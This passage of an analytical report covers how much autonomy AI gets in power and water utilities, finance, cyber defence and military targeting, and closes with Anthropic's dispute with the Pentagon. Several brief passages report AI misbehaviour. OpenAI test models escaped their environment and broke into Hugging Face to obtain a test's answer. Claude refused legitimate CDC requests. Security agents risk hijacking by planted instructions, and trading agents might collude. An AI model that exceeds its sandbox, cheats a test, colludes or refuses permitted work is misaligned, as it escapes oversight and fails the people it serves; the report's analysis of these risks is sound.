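According to Wills in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, power plants use AI to detect equipment faults, predict maintenance needs and help operators decide faster. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) also lists market bidding and "plant operations", which could mean anything from displaying data to controlling equipment.

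State regulators have only recently begun asking utilities how they use AI. Mondaq reports that by August 2026 no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in operations. Only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry, asking electric, gas and water utilities about AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. In September New York ordered its utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as growing uses.

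Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel asked for a similar review in October. Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (2026) reports that the request covers electric, gas and water systems. Tong said he knew that the state's utilities used AI, but the extent of that use is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). In November FERC, the federal energy regulator, told companies that they remain responsible for trades an AI system directs, as Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) explains. This guidance concerns energy trading, not grid control.

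Outsiders know little about how water utilities use AI. Regulators have asked utilities about it, but these inquiries do not establish whether any utility lets a model set chemical doses or run pumps. The evidence also does not show what AI does in nuclear plants, but that does not mean the plants do not use it.

The situation is similar in Finnish industrial networks, which the IT company Advania surveyed in a report published in November 2026. ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa* reports that Advania's head of networking, Timo Lindfors, knew of no Finnish operational technology (OT) site where AI changed the network without human approval. As a seller of network services, Advania has limited knowledge, but it has little reason to understate adoption. Lindfors expects AI to start with tasks whose effects people can contain, and to need a plan for reversing each change.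 He says the limits will loosen as these uses succeed, as Google also said of its plans for cooling.

India's power minister said in October that the government was still exploring AI for grid management. The renewable energy minister added that human oversight must remain central to critical grid operations, according to Hindustan Times' *'Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance'*.

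More ambitious systems are at the research or pilot stage. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support grid operators in real time. In a pilot called eGridGPT, the US laboratory NREL tested a system that recommends actions and checks them on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. According to Energy Central, an industry forum, operators keep authority over decisions.

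The electricity research institute EPRI (2026) says AI is moving rapidly from pilots to deployment. In August it announced a project to build a common risk framework that will include levels of autonomy. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists the grid operators PJM and MISO and several of the largest US utilities among the founding members. The industry is still writing a shared method for deciding how much autonomy is acceptable, while its members are already deploying AI.

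Suppliers' claims warrant more caution. GE Vernova's *AI Enters the Power Grid Control Room* presents AI as "the way of the future for grids", but a product page is not evidence that anyone has handed over control. Buyers also have reason for doubt, as *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) cites data from across industries in which 95 per cent of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments.

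### When a recommendation becomes a decision

A person using one of these advisory systems makes the decision in practice only if they could recognise a bad recommendation and would then do something else. They need time, information from another source, enough skill to work out an alternative, and freedom to refuse. The usual defence of these systems is that a person makes the decision, but requiring someone to press the button ensures this only formally.

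The time people have to check a model's advice varies enormously. The agencies give a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. An engineer who receives that warning can inspect the machine, ask a colleague and ignore the warning if it is wrong. An operator who receives ERCOT's hypothetical load-shedding advice might have minutes, which could be enough to accept or reject it but not to repeat the analysis.

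NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, has recorded events in which more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load disconnected within seconds. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports NERC's warning that such events can unfold faster than operators can respond. When events move that fast, people have to decide beforehand what automatic equipment will do.

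Ignoring a recommendation is also riskier in an emergency. An operator who ignores a maintenance recommendation leaves a working generator running, but one who ignores advice to cut off a district may lose the whole grid and then have to explain why they overruled the system. Following a bad recommendation is probably easier to defend, so operators are under the most pressure to accept advice in emergencies, when they have the least time to check it.

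Even an operator with plenty of time may have no independent information to check the AI against. The agencies warn that people who rely too much on AI can miss safety-related information that the AI misses. ERCOT's forecasting tools average the results of seven types of model, which helps when one of them is wrong. But if all seven learned from the same faulty readings, the average would be wrong too, and so might every decision that relied on it. A digital twin has the same weakness if it takes its data from the same sensors as the system it is checking.

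There is a good argument for advice despite these problems. Grid operators already have more data than they can absorb, and CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, sees AI as a way to help with the overload. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a survey of 15 Nordic grid operators, who saw automation as essential because an increasingly volatile grid needs more active balancing. They also worried about reliability, stress and skills, partly because of bad experiences with too many tools and outdated systems. Fifteen questionnaires cannot show how people behave in an emergency, but they are a reminder that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much, and that dismissing a correct warning can also cause a blackout.

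The protection that human approval provides depends on the operator's attention. As a rough example, suppose the water utility's assistant recommends 20 doses a day and one in 200 is dangerously wrong, or one every ten days. If the operator catches nine in ten, a wrong dose reaches the water about once in 100 days. If she catches only 13.6 per cent, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, one gets through about every 12 days. At that rate her approval adds almost no protection, though trained plant operators should do better.

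Suppose the utility lets the assistant set the doses, within fixed limits that block half of the wrong ones. A wrong dose would then get through every 20 days, which is less often than with the inattentive operator but five times as often as with the attentive one. A utility that does not know which kind of operator it has cannot tell whether giving the assistant control would make the water safer. It could find out by putting wrong recommendations into a training simulator and counting how many its staff accept.

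It could also put the same limits on the advisory system. If the limits and the attentive operator caught errors independently, only one wrong dose would reach the water every 200 days. They would partly complement each other, since a limit reliably stops an extreme dose, while a person may notice that an ordinary-looking dose is wrong because a filter is out of service that morning. Most of Google's safeguards would have worked with an operator approving each change, so they cannot by themselves justify removing her. Whether removing her is justified depends on what her time costs and how many errors she actually catches.

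## Payments, trading and other financial authority

Banks and trading firms let software handle money long before AI agents existed, so they have had more practice than water utilities at limiting what the software can do. Their limits work best against losses that start inside one firm and are much less effective when many firms' systems react to the same event in the same way.

### From research to trading

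The main financial uses of AI differ in what a system may commit and in who can undo a mistake.

| Use | What the system may commit | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and research | Nothing | The reader, by ignoring them |
| Credit recommendations | Nothing until the lender accepts one, then the lender's money for the length of the loan | The lender, until it signs the contract |
| Initiating payments | The money in an account, or as much of it as the limits allow | The bank or card company in some cases, otherwise only the recipient |
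| Trading | A firm's or client's capital, and often borrowed money as well | Usually nobody: the firm can only trade back at the current price |

A firm can move a system down this table gradually. For example, a lender whose staff accept nearly every recommendation might automate small loans first. Trading mistakes are the hardest to reverse, because the other party agreed to the trade in good faith and can normally keep what they bought. The mistake may also have moved the price against the firm that made it.

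In April 2025 most financial firms were near the top of the table, according to *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), a report by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole. In a 2024 survey, 72 per cent of firms were using or planning to use AI to improve internal processes, and 64 per cent were using or planning to use it to detect fraud. Some lenders used established machine-learning methods to screen applicants and to score and price loans, and insurers widely used AI in pricing.

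Specialist trading firms and some hedge funds used AI mainly to predict prices, inside rule-based systems with a person involved. They were also experimenting with neural networks that could trade with minimal human involvement. The Bank of England described two obstacles to this. Many markets have too little good data to train such a network, so it may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions. Risk managers may also be unable to tell why the network has taken a position, and so may not know whether to let it continue.

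### Which firms let agents act in 2026

A year later the FPC still saw little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting or trading. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) gives the firms' caution as one key reason. They thought the drawbacks of systems they could neither interpret nor predict would outweigh the benefits. That caution could fade quickly as models improve, and the committee expected the risks to grow.

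The most detailed figures come from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave, published in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86 per cent of them used AI. Only 105 completed the full survey, which asked about agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the results by level of autonomy:

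- 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled.
- 46 per cent had agents that could act within defined restrictions.
- 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy.
- 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy.

If all four figures refer to the 105 firms, the last one means about two firms. Legal 500 describes the 80 per cent slightly differently, as the share of firms with agents of any kind, most of them supporting human decisions. Neither version shows how many firms let agents pay or trade, since an agent that acts within restrictions might be sending money or correcting a customer's address. The 2024 survey also reported 2 per cent, but as the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, so the two figures cannot show a trend.

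Business Quarter reports that in November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions to be limited. In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said investors mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

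Some payments by AI agents are at the pilot stage. An FCA official told MPs in October that applications to the regulator's testing programmes included several such pilots. The FCA and the Treasury are also considering whether payment rules need to change for agents that initiate and carry out transactions, according to The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*.

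Some financial institutions restrict access to customer accounts by outside companies' agents. This protects customers, though it may also protect the institutions from competition. The FPC thinks it is still unsettled who should compensate a customer when an agent's payment goes wrong. To answer that, a bank has to establish which system started the payment, whom it represented and what authority it had. All three are harder to establish when an agent logs in with the customer's password. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority. It also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses.

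### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers in US shares, lost over 460 million dollars because of a faulty software update. It is the best-documented case of trading software doing more than its owner intended, though it did not involve AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

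Knight's routing system split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the program that counted the shares already bought or sold. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop once it had filled an order, but Knight did not test for this.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

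When the market opened, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails about a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them. While looking for the fault, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused flagged orders to start Power Peg on those servers too.

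In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost roughly $10 million a minute.

Several of Knight's earlier decisions resemble those behind the coding-agent accidents. Leaving an unused function on a server must have seemed harmless, like leaving an unused access token on a laptop. An update to another part of the system then changed what the function could do, though nobody had decided to give it that authority.

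### Trade limits and total limits

In the Knight accident, the firm needed a limit on the total size of its trades. The average trade was for about a hundred shares, so a limit on the size of each trade would have stopped almost none of them.

When Knight's accident happened, US brokers already had to limit both the size of each order and total exposure. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. It requires automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if its price, size or repetition suggests an error, or if it would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital threshold set in advance. The broker chooses the thresholds. It must have direct and exclusive control over the automatic controls and review them every year.

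The SEC intended brokers to count each order toward the threshold when it is entered, whether or not it leads to a trade. The threshold therefore limits the exposure a firm could take on through its orders. If a firm counts only completed trades, a fast system can send thousands of orders before the total reflects them.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. But it had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order, and relied on people watching a screen that showed positions after the trades. At around 1,500 trades a second, they had little chance of keeping up. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

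The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to the difference between purchases and sales or to their sum. Knight's purchases and sales largely offset each other, so the difference was about 350 million dollars, while the sum was 6.65 billion. Offsetting positions reduce the risk from a general rise or fall in the market, but Knight still had to get rid of both sides at whatever prices it could find.

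When an AI agent trades through a US broker, its orders pass through the same controls whichever model produced them. This gives trading an advantage over many other uses of agents, because the broker can decide how much it is prepared to lose and test the control that enforces that limit, without having to predict what the model will do.

### When similar models sell together

Supervisors are more worried about a fall in prices that no firm's limits would prevent. The Financial Stability Board (2024), an international body that monitors the financial system, listed four weaknesses that AI could worsen, which are "market correlations", dependence on outside suppliers, cyber risk and model risk. The FPC raised the concern about correlations in April 2025.

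Suppose ten investment firms each hold 1 billion pounds of the same bond. Each uses an AI model that sells 100 million pounds' worth if the price falls by 2 per cent, and another 200 million if it falls by 3 per cent. Every 100 million sold lowers the price by another 0.1 percentage points. (These numbers are invented, and real markets respond less neatly.)

Bad news now takes 2 per cent off the price. A risk reviewer at one firm calculates that its sale will increase the fall to 2.1 per cent, which is no cause for alarm. But all ten models sell, so the fall reaches 3 per cent, which triggers the second round of sales and brings the total fall to 5 per cent. If only nine firms had used such a model, the fall would have stopped at 2.9 per cent. The tenth firm therefore adds more than 2 percentage points to the fall by adopting the model, yet its review would look the same as the first firm's.

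Each model did what its owner wanted and reduced a holding that had become riskier. None malfunctioned, so this was not a common-cause failure. The market access rule would not have helped either, because selling reduces a firm's exposure and moves it further below the firm's threshold.

The Bank of England suggests that models might behave alike because many firms buy them from the same few suppliers, train them on the same data or independently arrive at similar designs. Borrowing makes a sell-off worse, because lenders may demand repayment as prices fall and force a firm to sell before its model would have. Each firm also bears only part of the damage its selling does to the price, so it has little reason to hold back.

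Similar problems could arise in lending and deposits. If many lenders build on a component with a hidden error, they could all underestimate the same risk, in a common-cause failure. The FPC also warned in November that autonomous systems could make deposits move faster. If thousands of savers let agents move their money, the agents could react to a worrying report about a bank by emptying accounts before its managers had time to respond.

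There is a good case that markets will stay diverse. Investors have different goals, and some want to buy when others sell. If only three of the ten firms used the selling rule and another firm's model bought £300 million worth after a 2 per cent fall, that purchase would absorb all the sales. The Bank of England cites the Financial Stability Board's point that AI lets investment managers offer clients more customised portfolios, which could make markets less correlated. Better risk management might also mean that fewer firms are forced to sell.

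Current practice partly supports this reply. The trading firms and hedge funds that the Bank consulted tended to build their models in-house, and their experiments suggested that no single technique generally did best, so they had little reason to converge on one. Investors who adopt general-purpose agents from a few AI companies may be less varied, even if each gives its agent different instructions.

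Firms can also sell at the same time without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds that borrow heavily to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. When some reduced their borrowing, they apparently helped push up French government borrowing costs. The effects on other markets were limited, and the market in UK government bonds continued to work well. Similar strategies can therefore amplify a fall in prices without causing a crisis. AI would add to this existing weakness, probably by making reactions faster and harder to explain.

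Autonomous models might also cause trouble by learning from one another. A model could learn that it profits from turmoil and trade in ways that make turmoil more likely. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, has warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

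So far the concern rests mostly on reasoning and on episodes that involved no AI agents. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank of England was taking a "wait and see" approach. She said it was developing simulations with international partners to find out when trading agents herd, and whether designers could write public goals into their objectives. Project Logos, run with the Bank for International Settlements, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. A simulation can give every agent the same model and vary only their data or instructions, which nobody could do in a real market. The results will depend heavily on how the designers assume prices respond to sales.

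Supervisors would also need data from real markets, and they have little. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the Financial Stability Board's view that market correlations are among the AI risks that are "particularly difficult to monitor". The board has since produced 12 practices for responsible adoption, including management oversight, testing and incident management. These should help a firm avoid a failure like Knight's, but a firm that follows them all may still not know that other firms have bought the same model.

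Supervisors are more urgently worried about AI's effect on cyberattacks than about herding. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 governments in August that it was the most immediate concern, according to Mint's *AI cyber risk is biggest immediate threat to global financial system*. But firms could change their minds about letting agents trade before supervisors have collected the missing data.

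Breeden has raised the possibility of circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop market-wide trading if faulty models caused a collapse. In the ten-firm example, a halt when the price had fallen by 2.5 per cent would interrupt the first round of selling and give people time to look for buyers. It would also prevent investors who urgently needed cash from selling. Unless the firms changed their models during the halt, the selling would start again as soon as the market reopened.

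## Cyber defence and military functions

Cyber defenders and armed forces have a reason to remove human approval because their opponents benefit from any delay. Water utilities and lenders mostly lack this reason. Defenders and armed forces also have to grant unusually broad permissions. For example, software that protects a computer needs more control over it than most of the computer's users have.

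### Privileged access in cyber defence

Security staff spend much of their time on alerts, which monitoring software produces when something looks suspicious, such as a login from an unexpected country. Many alerts are harmless, and there are often too many to investigate. An AI model can help by summarising them, but it needs more access for each further task.

| What the AI does | Access it needs | What happens if it is wrong |
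|---|---|---|
| Summarises alerts | Read access to the alerts | An analyst may overlook an attack |
| Investigates an alert | Read access to logs, emails and files across the organisation | The same, and anyone who hijacks the AI can read all of this too |
| Isolates a machine | Power to cut any protected machine off from the network | Work on that machine stops until someone reconnects it |
| Changes configurations, such as firewall rules or user accounts | Administrator rights | It may lock out staff, or leave an opening that nobody notices |

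The AI becomes easier to attack at the second task, because investigating an intrusion means reading what the intruder wrote, including any planted instructions.

Isolating machines is probably the most tempting task to automate. Suppose an intruder needs 30 minutes to get from an employee's laptop to the company's main file server, and the analyst on night duty takes 45 minutes to respond. An agent that immediately isolates the laptop stops the intrusion. If the alarm was false, the employee loses an hour's work. But if the agent isolates the computer a utility's operators use to monitor their pumps, it could do more harm than the intruder would have.

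The owner could therefore let the agent isolate office laptops without approval, but not servers or control-room computers. The owner would also need to limit how many machines the agent can isolate in an hour. Without that limit, an attacker could fake enough signs of intrusion to make the agent shut down the whole company, even if each isolation looked reasonable. Knight Capital needed the same kind of limit on its total trades.

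Security software can do this sort of damage without any AI. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, because its software ran deep inside the operating system.

### Australia's advice on expanding autonomy

Waiting for approval also carries risks. The Australian government's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), warns in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) that attackers may use AI to find software flaws, write code that exploits them within hours and target many victims at once. A company that takes two weeks to approve each security fix would be exposed for most of that time. ASD also says AI can help defenders prioritise risks, detect threats, respond and recover, according to Digital Watch's *Australia's ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence*.

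On 24 July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice prompted by an incident at OpenAI. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to test the maximum hacking ability of several models. To get the test's solution, the models exploited an unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work.

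ASD nevertheless encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI agents for cyber defence. It advised them to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, with autonomy "increasing only as confidence and assurance measures mature". Assurance is evidence that a system will behave as intended. ASD also recommended giving agents the minimum permissions they need, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and making sure people can review and reverse what agents do.

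ASD officially supports gradual expansion if each step follows from evidence, but it does not specify how much evidence a step requires. After six months without an incident, a security team may feel confident enough to let its agent change firewall rules, even though nobody has tested how the agent behaves during an attack.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency and other partners in May, recommends that organisations consider whether they can reduce or eliminate a low-value repetitive task before giving it to an agent. If one badly written rule produces thousands of false alerts, for example, someone can fix the rule instead of having an agent sort the alerts.

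### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven is the best-known case of military AI moving gradually from sorting information towards decisions about force. The US Department of Defense launched it in 2017. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive* (2026) describes the project's original purpose as detecting, tagging and tracking objects or people in images and video from drones, satellites and other sources. Analysts still decided what a tagged object was and whether it mattered. A wrong label could mislead them, but several other decisions had to be made before a strike.

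Google supplied some of the early software. After thousands of employees protested in 2018, it decided not to renew its contract, and the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

Around 2022 the Pentagon began dividing the work between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, and its Chief Digital and AI Office. By then the aim had widened to combining many sources. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System, which brings together information ranging from the weather to troop locations. People still decided how to act on the combined information, but a user who sees only the combined result may find it harder to notice that one of the sources is wrong.

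By early 2024 Maven was helping to propose targets for attack. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that it had helped find targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. She said a person checked the AI's output at every step. Her command had also tested software that recommended an order of attack and which weapons to use. It found that the software often did worse than people, which gave the military a reason not to extend the AI's role.

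In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to 480 million dollars for the Maven AI system, initially covering five combatant commands, most of which run US operations in one region of the world. A year later it raised the maximum to nearly 1.3 billion dollars. By March 2026 every combatant command used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

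By then, the system included several large language models. Manson and Eastland report in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that one was Anthropic's Claude, which people familiar with the matter called central to US operations against Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using such tools in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions.

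How much those final calls add depends partly on how much time people have to make them. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which was using Maven in exercises. About 20 people there matched the output of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps wanted to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Split equally among 20 people, that would give each person 72 seconds per decision. This may be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but it leaves little time to look for information the software missed.

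Little is publicly known about how these steps were reviewed. The organisations responsible for Maven have said almost nothing about it since 2022, and a former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop of "a lack of transparency".

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, which has its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of the fiscal year in September. Probasco said the armed services do not really start organising training and maintenance until a system has this status, so Maven was in use across the military before it had formalised training. She also thought it had grown so quickly because it had so little structure.

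Feinberg's order also moves responsibility for approving the security of Maven and its cloud infrastructure from the geospatial agency to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Feinberg told the same office to plan how to speed up the wider network of sensors, weapons and decision-makers that Maven may join. Having one office do both could remove unnecessary delays, but it leaves nobody whose only job is to check whether the system is ready.

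The former official was more worried about how the military might use Maven next. With its new status, Maven could "in theory" become a command-and-control platform, with the military "doing targeting off of it" instead of passing proposed targets to people for review.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means using force against it.

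Under the directive, senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They consider whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and whether the weapon works as intended in realistic tests. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles.

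Maven falls outside the definition because it proposes a target, a person selects it and a separate weapon attacks it. Even a missile launcher with Maven's functions built in might be exempt from the senior review. The directive does not require that review for semi-autonomous weapons, which include those that find, identify and prioritise potential targets but leave the selection to an operator.

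This distinction is sensible for a rule about machines that attack on their own. But it depends on whether a person selects the target, not on how much time or information that person has. An operator who spends an hour checking a proposed target and one who accepts it after 72 seconds have both selected it. A targeting system can therefore take over more and more of the work without triggering the review.

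Commanders must still follow the law of armed conflict and their rules of engagement for each strike, and US policy requires human control of nuclear launch without exception. But a legal review of one strike can establish that a particular building is a lawful target without addressing whether the command has come to rely on software for most of its targets.

### The case for speed, and the objections

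Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in his department's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 that military AI is a race and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave entirely as its users intend. In the section on responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

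There are good reasons to take this argument seriously. A mobile missile launcher may have moved by the time a slow headquarters decides to attack it. Overworked analysts also misidentify people and buildings, so the old methods endanger civilians too. A force that waits for a nearly perfect system learns less about how AI fails in practice than one that uses an imperfect system early. Feinberg made a similar argument for Maven, which he said would give commanders a "decision advantage".

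The case for speed is strongest when seconds matter, as they do for a ship under missile attack, and Directive 3000.09 already allows for such cases. The case is weaker for fixed targets that planners have known about for weeks. Outsiders lack the data to compare the risk of AI errors with the risk of delay, because the military publishes little about either.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. In 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force.

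They argue that the law requires people to judge the circumstances of an attack, such as whether a fighter is surrendering or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. They regard the time this takes as part of civilians' protection, whereas the strategy aims to reduce it. The ICRC has also warned that people may trust systems like Maven too readily, and that a faster pace leaves less time for these judgements. But a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would probably not cover systems like Maven, just as Directive 3000.09 does not.

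Supporters of arms control add that if every side speeds up, none gains an advantage and all have less time to prevent a mistake. Hegseth's side can reply that a government could sign a treaty and cheat, because inspectors would struggle to tell whether a weapon's software waits for human approval. This objection seems stronger for software than for missiles, which satellites can count. It is a weaker argument for speed in uses where no opponent makes speed necessary.

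### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute over the "any lawful use" clause tested how far an AI supplier can restrict military use. The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

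In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

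The Pentagon held that no company should decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. No commander would want to make that call during an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

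Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the think tank AFPI, which supported the government in court, said more generally that a company could not expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

When Anthropic did not give way by 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and said the company would continue to serve the department for up to six months. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label officials normally use for companies tied to foreign adversaries. A memorandum of 5 March gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

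The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found the department had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a national-security risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

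On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought it would probably grant the request.

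### A supplier's power and the cost of withdrawal

The two rulings describe different ways a supplier can limit use. Judge Lin's court found that Anthropic's terms were purely contractual. Once the company has delivered a model to the Pentagon, it cannot monitor its use, change it or shut it down. The appeals court emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. These restrictions work without any action from Anthropic at the time, because they are part of how the model behaves.

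A contract restrains only a customer that chooses to keep to it or fears a lawsuit. Training a model to refuse certain requests works without the customer's cooperation, but the model may also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help resolve the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use. This testing should reveal many unwanted refusals, but it may miss those that occur only in unusual operations.

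Anthropic therefore had most of its power before delivering a model and when negotiating a contract, and even then it could withhold only its own product. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, much as other companies continued Maven after Google left. By setting a limit, a supplier can avoid taking part in a use it objects to and perhaps delay that use, but the limit does little to prevent the use if competitors accept the work.

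The government's response could also make other suppliers less willing to set limits. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials made this argument to the appeals court in October. They said companies could not commit to developing AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get them blacklisted. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

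Withdrawing Claude was hard for the Pentagon too. Until shortly before the break, it was the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud, and the military kept using it against Iran after the ban. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown, told Manson and Eastland that removing it would be "painful for all involved". Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The department was relying on Claude in a war while calling it an unacceptable risk, although an orderly transition is a normal precaution.

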